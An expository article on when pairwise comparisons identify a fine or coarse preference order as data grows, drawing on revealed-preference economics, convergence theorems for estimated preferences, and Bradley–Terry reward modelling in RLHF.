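# Whether Pairwise Comparisons Identify a Fine or a Coarse Preference Order as Data Grows

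## Preference orders, pairwise comparisons and the ways data can grow

In a pairwise comparison, a person chooses between two options and a researcher records the choice. Economists use these comparisons to learn what experimental subjects prefer. Companies that build AI systems pay annotators to pick the better of two chatbot replies. A labeller is anyone who makes these choices, whether subject or annotator. In both settings, the researcher wants to infer from these choices an order over all the options, which also covers pairs that no labeller compared.

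As answers accumulate, the order can become more detailed until every pair is ranked. It can also stay incomplete however many questions are asked, or lose rankings it had before. The outcome depends on the kind of answers collected and on what the researcher assumes about the people who give them.

### Orders over four options

An order is a transitive ranking, meaning that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. A complete order ranks or ties any two options, while a partial order leaves some pairs unranked. Names vary between fields, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists a complete order that allows ties as a "weak ordering". It also notes that people often don't need a complete order. For example, someone who must take one of five objects and knows which one she likes best can leave the other four unranked.

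Suppose a labeller is comparing four options, A, B, C and D, which make six pairs. She first chooses A over B, A over C and C over D. Transitivity adds A over D. Her answers don't yet rank B against C or D, so the order is partial. Of the 24 possible orders without ties, three fit her answers: ABCD, ACBD and ACDB. After she compares the other three pairs, only ABCD fits. The researcher then shows her B and C a second time, and she chooses C.

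| Answers so far | Pairs ranked | Pairs left open |
|---|---|---|
| Three: A over B, A over C, C over D | AB, AC, CD, and AD by transitivity | BC, BD |
| Six: also A over D, B over C, B over D | All six, in the order ABCD | None |
| Seven: C over B on a second asking, conflicting pair dropped | AB, AC, AD, BD, CD | BC |

One order is finer than another, and the second is coarser than the first, if the first contains every ranking in the second. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) use the terms this way in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, a paper on judging people's welfare when their choices conflict. The order after six answers is finer than the order after three. The order after seven is coarser than the order after six, even though the researcher has more data.

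That last step depends on a rule that the researcher has to supply. The rule in the table is to drop a pair when two answers about it conflict. Another researcher might declare B and C tied, which means judging them equally good rather than making no judgement about them. A third might treat one of the answers as a slip and keep asking until a clear majority forms. If the majority favoured C, the new order would be ACBD, which is neither finer nor coarser than ABCD, because each contains a ranking that the other lacks.

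Even when no answers conflict, their number is a poor guide to how fine the order is. If the labeller's first three answers had been A over B, B over C and C over D, transitivity would have completed the order. Answers can also conflict when no question is repeated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer of Christmas ornaments who compares three boxes, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison, she is indifferent between the two boxes on the other two colours. Each answer makes sense alone, but no transitive order contains all three.

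### What unlimited data would settle

A pair can remain unranked because the researcher has too few answers, or because no number of answers of that kind would rank it. The first is a problem of estimation and the second is a problem of identification. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of how econometricians use the term "identification", calls a quantity identified if it is uniquely determined by the model's assumptions and everything one could learn from unlimited amounts of the data in question.

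Suppose that a labeller sees B and C 100 times and picks B 60 times. If her answers are independent of one another, the sampling error on that 60% is about five percentage points. With 10,000 answers it falls to about half a point, and it keeps shrinking as more answers come in. But repeating the three questions in the first row of the table would not rank B against C or D, even if the researcher asked them a million times and always got the same answers, because the three remaining line-ups would all have produced exactly these data.

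Tjalling Koopmans formalised the distinction in 1949, and *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) repeats its practical lesson, that more data of the same kind does not solve an identification problem. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives the example of a survey in which some outcomes go unobserved. A larger sample contains more observed outcomes but also more missing ones. A study that let labellers skip the pairs they found hard would have the same problem.

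Data can rule out some preference orders without identifying a single one. Economists call this partial identification when even unlimited data would leave a set of several candidates. Lewbel's example is a survey that records only the share of their budgets that households spend on food. If the average were 20%, the average share for clothing could be anywhere from zero to 80%, and more data on food would not narrow that range. In the four-option example, the set contains the three line-ups that fit the first three answers.

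All of this depends on the stated assumptions, including the table's assumption that a labeller strictly prefers the option she chooses. A labeller who must pick one option may care equally about both. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, say that a preference rationalises a set of choices if no choice contradicts it, and they note that complete indifference rationalises any set of choices. Unless the researcher restricts the preferences a labeller might have, the data can never rule out that she is indifferent between all the options. The line-ups counted above are the only candidates because ties were ruled out from the start.

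An order also contains less information than a scale of strengths. The numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 can represent the order ABCD, but so can 1,000, 3, 2 and 1, because the order fixes only which number is larger. On a scale, the sizes of the gaps matter too. Just as the step from 10 to 20 degrees on a thermometer equals the step from 20 to 30, a scale of preference would show whether a labeller prefers A to B more strongly than she prefers B to C. Data can therefore identify an order completely without identifying these strengths. Measuring them takes a different kind of evidence, such as her choices between lotteries or how often she picks one option over the other.

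### Three ways to collect more answers

The most obvious way to enlarge a set of comparisons is to ask about new pairs. Four options make six pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Chambers and colleagues study data that grow in this way. Each larger experiment contains the smaller ones, and where they draw pairs at random, their assumptions imply that the probability of repeating a pair is zero. Their recovery theorems concern whether the orders that fit such data converge to a single order.

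A researcher can instead show the same pair to the same labeller again. If she always gives the same answer, the repeats add little information. If her answers vary, the researcher learns how often she chooses each option, such as the 60 choices in 100 above. That frequency may reflect the strength of her preference or her carelessness.

The third way is to ask in new circumstances or ask new people. A circumstance of choice is a feature, such as framing, order or timing, that may change what a person chooses without changing the options. Economists call it a "frame" or an "ancillary condition". Bernheim and Rangel's examples include the time of the choice, the option labelled as the status quo, a prominent default and exposure to an arbitrary number.

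Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, describe a case in which repeating a question and changing its circumstances give different results. A decision maker receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order and chooses A. An observer concludes that he prefers A, but he ignores the contents and likes whichever file is on top. If he were asked a hundred times with the same pile, he would choose A every time, which would seem to be strong evidence for the observer's conclusion, even though he would choose B if the pile were turned over.

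The researcher partly decides what counts as a repeated question and what counts as a new circumstance. When the labeller in the table chose B over C and later C over B, perhaps she answered at random, or perhaps the time of day mattered. The researcher could even treat the time as part of the option, so that "B in the morning" and "B in the afternoon" are different options and the conflict disappears. Bernheim and Rangel warn against carrying this too far, because if every feature of a decision were built into the options, each option would occur in only one decision, and choices would offer little guidance about anything else.

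Adding new labellers raises a similar difficulty, because two labellers who disagree about B and C may each be consistent in their own answers. A new pair can fill a gap in an order, a repeated answer can strengthen or weaken an existing ranking, and an answer from a new labeller can confirm or contradict it. A data set may grow in all three ways at once, so its size alone doesn't show how fine an order it supports.

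### What the comparisons are for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes three stages for language models. Developers first train the model to imitate replies that people have written. Next, annotators compare two replies to the same prompt. In one of the survey's examples, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is, and the annotator prefers a reply naming Cyril Ramaphosa to one naming Jacob Zuma. The developers use many such choices to fit a reward function, which gives each reply a number meant to represent how much people prefer it. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its replies score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage model. Without the penalty, training could exploit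 flaws in the reward function.

To fit the rewards, developers need an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two replies, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. If the rewards are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being chosen. If they differ by 1, the reply with the higher reward has a 73% chance. The developers look for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. This function gives a number to every reply, including replies that no annotator has seen, so it always produces a complete order, even if the annotators' choices support few of the rankings in it.

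Economists also use choices to judge whether a change makes a person better off. Most of them once thought of this in terms of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone. Choices can be observed, and an economist who relies on them is less tempted to substitute her own view of a good life for the person's. Bernheim and Rangel distinguish two versions of this idea. In one, choices matter because they reveal the person's true objectives. In the other, which they adopt and which Bernheim traces to the beginnings of revealed preference theory, choice itself defines welfare. Rubinstein and Salant object that economists who discuss welfare are thinking of a person's state of mind. They imagine someone who consistently chooses whatever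 makes him least happy, so that his choices yield a perfectly consistent order that is the reverse of how happy the options make him. Bernheim and Rangel's version must also handle conflicting choices, so their unambiguous choice relation ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available.

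## One fixed preference: when more pairs converge on a single order

Suppose a labeller has one fixed preference and always answers in line with it. Then only answers about new pairs add information. Whether these answers converge on a single order depends on how many options there are and which preferences the researcher is willing to consider.

### Sorting a finite list

With a finite list of options and no ties, a researcher can learn the complete order by asking about every pair. This takes 4,950 questions for 100 options, but transitivity makes most of them unnecessary if the researcher sorts the options one at a time. The researcher first asks the labeller to compare each new option with the middle one in the order built so far. If the labeller prefers the new option, it also ranks above everything in the lower half, so the next question is about the middle of the upper half. Each answer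 roughly halves the number of possible places, so the hundredth option needs at most seven questions and the whole list at most 573. No method can guarantee to finish in fewer than 525, because 100 options have more than 2^524 possible orders and, in the worst case, each answer rules out no more than half of those that remain.

As a consistent labeller answers more questions, the order only becomes finer. The researcher never has a reason to withdraw a ranking, and the order is complete after the last question.

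### Why continuity is not enough

Many experiments use options that vary continuously, such as sums of money, bundles of goods or lotteries, so there are infinitely many pairs to compare. Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2021) note in *Exact inference from finite market data* that some pairs remain undetermined after any fixed number of answers. The researcher has to infer the labeller's preferences about these pairs from answers about similar ones.

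Economists usually justify this step by assuming that preferences are continuous, which means that if a labeller strictly prefers x to y, she also prefers any option close enough to x over any option close enough to y. But continuity doesn't determine how close those options must be.

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Preference identification*, an earlier version of their paper on recovering preferences, give an example in which the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the labeller always prefers the larger number. The researcher compares fractions strictly between 0 and 1 and, given unlimited time, would compare every pair of them. With all of these answers, the researcher could be sure that the labeller does not prefer 0 to 1. If she did, continuity would require her to prefer some fraction close to 0 to some fraction close to 1, and one of her answers would contradict that.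 After any finite number of answers, however, some continuous preference still fits all of them and ranks 0 strictly above 1.

A wrong candidate is easy to construct with a utility function, a rule that gives better options higher numbers. Suppose the smallest fraction tested so far is 0.01. Let the utility of every number from 0.01 upwards equal the number itself. Below 0.01, let utility rise steeply as the numbers get smaller, until it reaches 2 at 0. This function has no jumps and agrees with every answer, but 0 has the highest utility of all. A question about 0.001 would refute it, but the researcher could then draw a steeper function that starts to rise below 0.001. More questions eventually rule out each wrong candidate, but there is always another that fits the answers so far.

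Asking about 0 and 1 directly would settle that pair but leave the same problem for other pairs. Chambers and colleagues prove that, whatever continuous preference the labeller has, the researcher can choose a continuous preference after each answer that fits all the answers so far, and these choices can still approach indifference among all options.

After k answers, their construction divides the space of options into cells at most 1/k across, so that no cell contains two of the options used so far. It gives each option the labeller has seen a utility between 0 and 1 that agrees with her answers. Elsewhere in each cell, utility rises to 2 at one point and falls to −2 at another. The resulting preference fits every answer. But for any two options x and y, there is an option with utility 2 very close to x and one with utility −2 very close to y, and vice versa. The estimate therefore ranks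 some pairs almost identical to x and y in one direction and some in the other.

As k grows, the cells shrink and these conflicting pairs move closer to x and y. Chambers and colleagues count two preferences as close if they lead to the same choices from nearly the same pairs. The estimates keep ranking some options near x above options near y, and others the opposite way, so they converge to a tie between x and y. Since x and y could be any two options, all options are tied in the limit.

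This drift could occur even if the researcher knew that the labeller strictly prefers every option she chooses, because every estimate in the sequence ranks the chosen option strictly above the rejected one. The researcher could therefore have an estimate that fits a million correct answers and still have learned nothing about the pairs outside the experiment.

### Conditions for a single limit

To prevent the drift, a researcher has to rule out some preferences in advance. In their later paper, Chambers and colleagues ask how many. They start from a class of complete and continuous preferences that the labeller might have. After each answer, the researcher picks any preference in the class that fits the answers so far. Under the assumptions of their Theorem 1, the picks converge to the same preference in the class, whichever fitting preferences the researcher picks along the way. If the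 labeller's own preference is in the class, the picks converge to it.

One assumption is that every preference in the class is locally strict, a property that Border and Segal introduced in 1994. If x is at least as good as y, there must be options x′ and y′, arbitrarily close to x and y, such that x′ is strictly better than y′. Two options can still tie, but it must be possible to break the tie in either direction by changing them slightly. This excludes total indifference and any other preference with a whole region of ties. Without local strictness, total indifference would remain in the class and fit every answer, so the researcher could keep picking it however many comparisons were collected.

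Local strictness makes any two different preferences distinguishable. Suppose A ranks x at least as high as y, while B ranks y strictly above x. Because A is locally strict, it ranks some x′ near x strictly above some y′ near y. B is continuous, so it still ranks y′ strictly above x′ if they are near enough to x and y. Also by continuity, A and B disagree about every pair in a small region around x′ and y′. Once the experiment includes a pair from this region, the labeller's answer contradicts one of them.

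The class must also be closed, meaning that no sequence of preferences in it converges to a preference outside it. The class of all locally strict preferences on the numbers from 0 to 1 isn't closed. Consider a utility function that equals 1 at 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at 1/k, and then rises in a straight line back to 1 at 1. For each k above 1, the preference it represents is locally strict. As k grows, the low point moves towards 0, and in the limit 0 ties with every other number, while among the other numbers larger ones are better. This limit isn't locally strict, because 0 ties with 1 but no number near 0 is strictly better than any number near 1. If the experiment never uses 0, functions of this kind keep fitting the answers, and the researcher never finds out where 0 belongs.

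In the proof, each answer either shrinks the set of preferences that fit or leaves it unchanged. If at every stage some preference in the class fits the answers so far, closedness ensures that at least one preference fits all the answers. Local strictness ensures that no more than one does.

For this to work, the comparisons must be exhaustive in two ways. First, the options in the experiment must be dense, meaning that they eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible option. If the researcher leaves out a whole region, the answers will be consistent with almost any preference there. Second, the labeller must eventually compare every pair of options used in the experiment. For example, suppose a study uses red and white wines that vary continuously in sweetness. If the labeller compares reds only with reds and whites only with whites, the answers won't show whether they prefer a given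 red to a given white, even if the wines cover every level of sweetness.

The remaining assumption is a technical condition on the space of options that ordinary spaces of consumption bundles and lotteries satisfy. The theorem concerns only the order. *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that the estimated preferences can converge to the right one while the utilities that represent them do not.

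### When more is better

In many economic settings, the familiar assumption that preferences are monotone provides closedness. A preference over bundles of goods is monotone if it ranks a bundle with more of every good strictly above a bundle with less. The utility functions that cause the drift are not monotone, because they both rise and fall as quantities increase.

Kübler and colleagues give a short proof that shows how monotonicity helps. Suppose a labeller prefers 5 kg of rice and 2 kg of beans to 3 kg of rice and 4 kg of beans, but the experiment never includes this pair. By continuity, she would also choose a slightly smaller version of the first bundle over a slightly larger version of the second. A dense set of comparisons eventually contains such a pair, for example 4.9 kg of rice and 1.9 kg of beans against 3.1 kg of rice and 4.1 kg of beans. Once she chooses the first bundle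 in that pair, every monotone preference that fits her answers must also rank 5 kg of rice and 2 kg of beans above 3 kg of rice and 4 kg of beans.

The researcher therefore learns each of the labeller's strict preferences after finitely many answers, but can't say in advance how many. At any point, the rankings shared by all preferences that fit the answers so far form a partial order, which becomes finer as more answers come in. This order never contains an exact tie. If the labeller is indifferent between two bundles, the researcher can learn that she prefers a slightly larger version of either one to the other, but her answers would still fit a very weak preference between the original two.

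In the example with numbers from 0 to 1, monotonicity would determine the whole order without any comparisons. With two or more goods, it leaves open how much of one good makes up for a loss of another, so the comparisons have to supply that.

A researcher can use monotonicity without believing that people have a true preference. Chambers and colleagues show that, as comparisons accumulate, either the labeller's answers eventually rule out every monotone preference, or the greatest distance between any two monotone preferences that fit the answers shrinks to zero. In the second case, an economist who regards preferences only as summaries of choices can still limit the error in predictions about new pairs.

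Similar assumptions are plausible for other kinds of options. Most people would prefer a lottery that shifts probability from smaller to larger sums of money, and would rather receive a larger payment sooner than a smaller one later. Chambers and colleagues also name cases where monotonicity is unreasonable, such as the allocation of school places. The researcher would need a ranking of schools on which all families agree, but families want different schools, and the researcher may be trying to learn how their preferences differ.

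In such a case, the researcher can instead restrict the class to expected-utility preferences. Suppose that families compare lotteries over school places. A family with expected-utility preferences attaches a fixed value to each school and judges a lottery by its average value, weighted by the probabilities. Chambers and colleagues show that the class of all such preferences, excluding total indifference, meets their assumptions without any agreed ranking of the prizes. A small region of lotteries is enough for the experiment if every probability can vary within it, because the values that explain a family's choices there also determine its choices everywhere else.

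This shortcut relies on a strong claim about how people judge lotteries. If the comparisons cover the whole space, the researcher can detect a mistake in that claim, because a family with some other locally strict preference would eventually give answers that no expected-utility preference fits. Comparisons from a small region can't show whether the claim holds for choices outside it.

Even with monotonicity, each estimate can be transitive while the limit is not. In an example from Birgit Grodal (1974), the options are bundles of two goods, and several indifference curves, each joining bundles that the labeller likes equally, draw closer together near one bundle. In the limit, they all pass through it. That bundle then ties with bundles on different curves, although the labeller strictly prefers some of those to others. Chambers and colleagues do not find this very troubling, because no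 finite experiment reaches the limit and strict preferences remain transitive even there. A researcher who wants a fully transitive limit can add upper and lower bounds on how fast utility rises with the quantity of each good.

### Learning from purchases

Andreu Mas-Colell proved an earlier convergence result in 1978 for consumers who buy goods at given prices. A purchase gives more information than an answer to a pairwise comparison, since the consumer has chosen one bundle over everything else she could afford. He showed that as purchases are observed at more and more prices, the preferences that fit them converge to the one behind the consumer's demand.

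His result requires a limit on how sharply purchases can respond to changes in income, which pairwise comparisons don't need. Chambers and colleagues explain why with an example by Lloyd Shapley. Without such a limit, two different preferences can lead a consumer to buy the same bundles at all prices. A researcher who could offer her any two bundles would find a pair on which the preferences disagree, but budgets can't recreate every such pair.

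The researcher also cannot check the condition against the data. Kübler and colleagues prove that purchases, too, reveal each strict preference between two bundles after finitely many observations, under a similar restriction on preferences. They point out that no finite number of observations can test whether this restriction holds. In a later version of the paper, Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2022) relate this to work on machine learning by Beigman and Vohra, who found that the demand functions of consumers with monotone preferences are too varied to learn reliably from samples, even if the consumers also like balanced bundles. A restriction of this kind makes the functions learnable.

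### When the labeller makes mistakes

Labellers sometimes misread questions or press the wrong button, and then there may be no preference in the class that fits all their answers. Chambers and colleagues allow for such mistakes in their second model. The researcher draws the options in each pair at random, and the labeller sometimes chooses the one she likes less. The chance of a mistake can differ from pair to pair, but it must be below 50% whenever she has a strict preference.

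The researcher now looks for the preference in the class that contradicts the fewest answers. If one order contradicts 180 out of 1,000 answers and another contradicts 230, the first is the better estimate. Chambers and colleagues call this the Kemeny-minimising estimator, after the Kemeny distance, which is the number of pairs that two orders rank differently. The researcher can compute it without knowing how likely the labeller is to make a mistake on any pair.

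Theorem 2 states that this estimator is consistent, meaning that with enough answers it is almost certain to be as close as one likes to the labeller's preference. The assumptions about the class and the space of options stay the same, but the comparisons are now random draws rather than exhaustive. These draws must be able to reach every part of the space and have zero probability of producing a tie. If ties had a positive probability, the labeller's preference would be only partially identified.

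The estimator works because, on average, the labeller's own order contradicts fewer of her answers than any rival order does. Suppose a rival order disagrees with hers on 10% of pairs, and she makes a mistake on 30% of those. In 1,000 answers, about 100 will concern the disputed pairs. Her own order will contradict about 30 of these, and the rival will contradict about 70. On the other pairs, the two orders contradict the same number of answers. The gap of about 40 contradictions grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the random variation around it grows more slowly.

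The researcher does not have to ask about the same pair twice. Because nearby pairs almost always have the same right answer, the labeller's mistakes average out across them, much as they would if she answered one question many times. This works only if the class of preferences is not too flexible. Chambers and colleagues note that, for many common kinds of options, every finite set of answers has some locally strict preference that fits it perfectly, including the mistakes. Requiring the class to be closed prevents the researcher from treating those mistakes as part of the labeller's preference.

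Theorem 3 gives an upper bound on how many answers the researcher needs:

N(η, δ) = O((1 / r(η)²) × ln(1/δ))

Here N is the number of answers that guarantees an estimate within distance η of the labeller's preference, with probability at least 1 − δ. The O means that the bound holds up to a constant factor. The term r(η) is the smallest advantage, in expected agreement with the answers, that a labeller's true preference can have over a rival at least η away. If this advantage halves, the bound becomes four times as large. Reducing the risk of failure from 5% to 0.25% only about doubles the bound. The theorem also requires the class to have a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of pairs for which the class contains a preference to match every possible pattern of answers.

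For expected-utility preferences over d prizes, Chambers and colleagues show that the bound grows in proportion to 1/η^(8(d − 1)), where η is the permitted distance. This assumes that the researcher draws the lotteries uniformly at random and that the chance of a correct answer always exceeds 50% by at least some fixed margin. With three prizes, halving η multiplies the bound by 2^16, or 65,536. If the labeller's advantage over guessing instead shrinks in proportion to the difference in utility, the factor is 2^20, which is more than a million. These are worst-case guarantees, and a real experiment might need far fewer answers. Still, a proof that the estimates converge doesn't show that an experiment of practical size will bring them close to the truth.

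Consistency also requires the labeller to be more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one. This assumption is weak in that, unlike the Bradley–Terry model, it sets no formula for the probability of a choice. She could be right 51% of the time on one pair and 99% on another, in no particular pattern. But if she chose the worse option 60% of the time on some group of pairs, perhaps because it was more eye-catching, an order that reversed those pairs would contradict fewer of her answers than her own preference does. If the class contained such an order, collecting more answers would make the researcher more likely to choose it over the correct one. And if two options were so alike that she could only guess between them, no number of answers about such pairs would show which one she prefers.

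## How often each answer is given: strength of preference and resolution

When a labeller's answers to a repeated question vary, how often she gives each answer can show how strongly she prefers one option to the other. But the variation also makes the order itself harder to establish, because the researcher needs many answers to rank two options that the labeller likes almost equally.

### From frequencies to reward gaps

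A researcher who knows how often the labeller picks each option can run the Bradley–Terry formula backwards:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of answers in which the labeller chooses A over B. A share of 60% implies a reward gap of 0.41, 73% a gap of 1, and 90% a gap of 2.2. Rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent the same order as rewards of 1,000, 3, 2 and 1, but frequencies can distinguish them. The labeller would pick the top option over the second 73% of the time under the first set of rewards and practically always under the second.

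Even unlimited answers identify only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward changes none of the probabilities, so pairwise data carry no information about the level of the rewards, as Liu and colleagues note in their statistical survey. The researcher can set one option's reward to zero and measure the others relative to it.

Gaps also add up along a chain of comparisons. If the labeller picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the gap between A and C is 1.41, and she should pick A over C about 80% of the time. The researcher can work this out without asking about A and C, but only if a chain connects them. If the labeller compares A only with B and C only with D, the researcher can add any constant to the rewards of both C and D without contradicting an answer. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise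 Comparison Data?*, identify two factors that govern how many comparisons a researcher needs, this connectivity and the margin by which labellers favour one option over the other.

When a labeller always gives the same answer, the method can identify which option she prefers but not how strongly she prefers it. Suppose she picks A over B 100 times out of 100. A gap of 5 gives each of these answers a probability of 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives each a probability of 99.995%. Every increase in the gap makes the recorded answers more probable, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. The researcher can be 95% confident that her true rate of picking A is at least 97%, which corresponds to a gap of about 3.5, but the answers set no upper limit on the gap. More unanimous answers only raise the lower limit. Developers can keep the fitted rewards finite by penalising large values or stopping the training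 early, but the size of the gap then depends on the penalty or the stopping point.

### When the answers don't fit the model

The researcher can test the model with the chain of gaps. If the labeller in the example picked A over C only 65% of the time, no set of rewards would reproduce all three frequencies. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the standard fitting method then converges to the rewards whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones on average, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data.

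This weighting can decide the order. Suppose a labeller picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time. If the researcher asks about the three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards converge to a three-way tie. If the researcher rarely asks about A and C, the rewards converge to values that give the order ABC. If the researcher rarely asks about A and B, the order is BCA. In each case, more answers in the same proportions bring the estimate closer to a single limit, but that limit depends on how often the researcher asks about each pair.

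A good fit doesn't show that the gaps measure strength of preference either. Pukdee and colleagues consider data sets in which a developer draws the winning reply from one source and the losing reply independently from another, such as a good and a bad language model. The Bradley–Terry model fits these data exactly, and a reply's reward is the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the good source and its probability under the bad one. A reply that is three times as likely under the good source gets a reward of 1.1, even though nobody has expressed a preference.

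### How the choice of curve affects the gaps

A link function turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice. The logistic curve is one possible link function, and the psychologist Louis Thurstone used the normal curve in 1927. In his model, the labeller's impression of each option varies from moment to moment, following a normal distribution, and she picks the option that impresses her more at the time.

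The logistic and normal curves imply the same order, because both put the preferred option above 50%, but they imply different strengths of preference. Suppose the labeller picks A over B 99% of the time and C over D 73% of the time. Under the logistic curve, the gaps are ln(99) = 4.60 and 0.99, so the first is about 4.6 times as large as the second. Under the normal curve, the gaps are 2.33 and 0.61 standard deviations, so the first is about 3.8 times as large. Repeating these two questions could make the frequencies exact, but it would never show which ratio is right.

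Answers about other pairs can, in principle, help distinguish the logistic curve from the normal curve. If the labeller picks A over B 73% of the time, and B over C equally often, the logistic curve predicts she will pick A over C 88% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 89%. The researcher would need thousands of answers about each pair to detect a difference of one percentage point.

If the researcher assumes only that one rising curve relates reward gaps to choice probabilities for all pairs, and that options with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen, the data still identify the order of the options and a ranking of the gaps between them. If the labeller picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 65% of the time, the first gap is larger, but it could be twice as large or ten times as large. With a short list of options, the data only partially identify the strengths of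 preference.

When options vary continuously, as sweetness and sums of money do, the researcher can learn more, because equal frequencies imply equal gaps in reward whatever the shape of the curve. The researcher can look for an option B for which the labeller picks A over B exactly as often as she picks B over C. The reward of B is then halfway between those of A and C. Repeating the search between A and B, and between B and C, gives the quarter points, and further searches divide the gaps more finely. With unlimited answers, this identifies all the rewards once the researcher has chosen a zero and a unit, and it also reveals the curve.

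Unless the same curve relates preference gaps to choice frequencies for every pair, the frequencies don't show even which gaps are larger. A labeller might pick A over B 80% of the time because the two are easy to compare, and C over D only 65% of the time because she finds the descriptions confusing, although she cares more about the second choice. If the researcher assumes only that she picks the better option more than half the time, as when using the Kemeny-minimising estimator, the frequencies identify only the order. Even with a common curve, they measure each gap only relative to the labeller's own inconsistency, which researchers describe with a rationality parameter.

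### Choices between lotteries

Lotteries are a second way to measure strength of preference, and they work for a labeller who never contradicts herself. Suppose she prefers £100 to £40 and £40 to nothing. The researcher gives £100 a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0, and asks whether she would rather have £40 for certain or a 50% chance of £100. The researcher then raises the chance of winning if she takes the £40 and lowers it if she takes the lottery. For someone with expected-utility preferences, the chance at which she becomes indifferent is the utility of £40. Each answer halves the range in which this chance can lie, so ten answers narrow the range to about a tenth of a percentage point.

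The data here are answers about new pairs, and the researcher relies on a theory of how people evaluate risk instead of a link function. In *Recovering utility*, Chambers and colleagues ask when such a method succeeds as the experiment grows. They begin with an example in which the estimated preference is exactly right at every stage, but the estimated utilities do not approach the true ones. At stage k, the researcher divides the true utilities by k and adds a constant that keeps the overall size of the numbers at 1. For three prizes with true utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, the numbers at stage 100 are about 0.572, 0.577 and 0.582. They represent the right preference, but as k grows they approach three equal numbers, which represent total indifference.

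To rule this out, Chambers and colleagues use money prizes between a fixed minimum and maximum, and set the utility of the minimum to 0 and of the maximum to 1. They assume that the labeller evaluates ordinary lotteries by expected utility and never prefers one lottery to another that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every sum. Under these conditions, if the estimated preferences converge to hers, the estimated utilities converge too.

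The result also covers bets in which an uncertain event, such as the weather, determines which lottery the labeller gets, and it holds under several theories of how people treat that uncertainty. If the labeller assigns probabilities to the events and maximises expected utility, the researcher can recover both those probabilities and the labeller's utility for money.

The estimated preferences must converge first. Chambers and colleagues show that some sequence of experiments achieves this if the labeller's preference and all the estimates are continuous and respect dominance. Each estimate must also match her preference on ties, so if she is indifferent between two lotteries, the experimenter has to record that she would choose either. A study that forces her to pick one doesn't provide this information.

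The two measures of strength can disagree. Most people would choose £41 over £40 every time, so the best-fitting Bradley–Terry gap would be infinite, but the lottery method would show a tiny difference in utility. The lottery method measures how much risk a person would accept to get the better option, while choice frequencies measure how reliably she picks it. A developer who wants an AI system to weigh a small chance of a very bad outcome against a likely benefit needs something closer to the lottery measure.

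### Other signs of strength

Most RLHF data contain neither lotteries nor repeated questions. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) note that large data sets usually include each comparison only once, which makes it hard to infer strength of preference from the choices alone. They look for evidence of strength in other information, such as how quickly an annotator chose, how strong she said her preference was, or how many annotators agreed.

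These signals are hard to compare across people, since one annotator's slow answer may be another's fast one. ResponseRank therefore groups the comparisons, for example by annotator, and ranks them by strength only within each group. It then fits a reward function, favouring larger reward gaps for comparisons ranked higher. The signal only has to rise with strength within a group, so the method needs no formula to convert response times into rewards. For a group with a single comparison, the method reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

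Ranked gaps can also reveal which option is preferred in a pair that nobody has compared. If someone prefers A to C strongly and A to B only slightly, she must prefer B to C. Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet showed in 1955 that, under suitable assumptions, a full ranking of gaps identifies utility up to the choice of zero and unit.

In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of a Bradley–Terry model while using 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tested it on MultiPref, a data set in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot replies, with four workers judging each pair. They trained each version 30 times on different splits of the data and measured accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2.

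Agreement among the four annotators was the only signal that clearly helped. It raised the score by 3.0 percentage points, and the method matched the Bradley–Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs. The annotators' stated strength of preference added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times didn't help, perhaps because annotators also had to write justifications and rate several qualities of each reply.

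The successful signal counts how many of four people chose the same reply, so it is a kind of repeated answer. The 30% saving is in the number of pairs, and each pair needed four annotations, so a developer who normally buys one annotation per pair might not save money. Agreement among several people also does not necessarily measure how strongly any one of them feels.

### How many answers it takes to separate two options

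To estimate strength, a researcher needs accurate frequencies. To rank a pair, it is enough to know which side of 50% the frequency is on. Suppose a labeller picks the better option with probability 0.5 + e, and her answers are independent. After n answers, the majority is wrong only if her observed rate falls short of the true rate by at least e. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability of this:

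P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−2ne²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives n = ln(20) / (2e²), or about 1.5/e².

| How often she picks the better option | Bradley–Terry gap | Answers sufficient for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 29 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 150 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 600 |
| 51% | 0.04 | 15,000 |
| 50.1% | 0.004 | 1.5 million |

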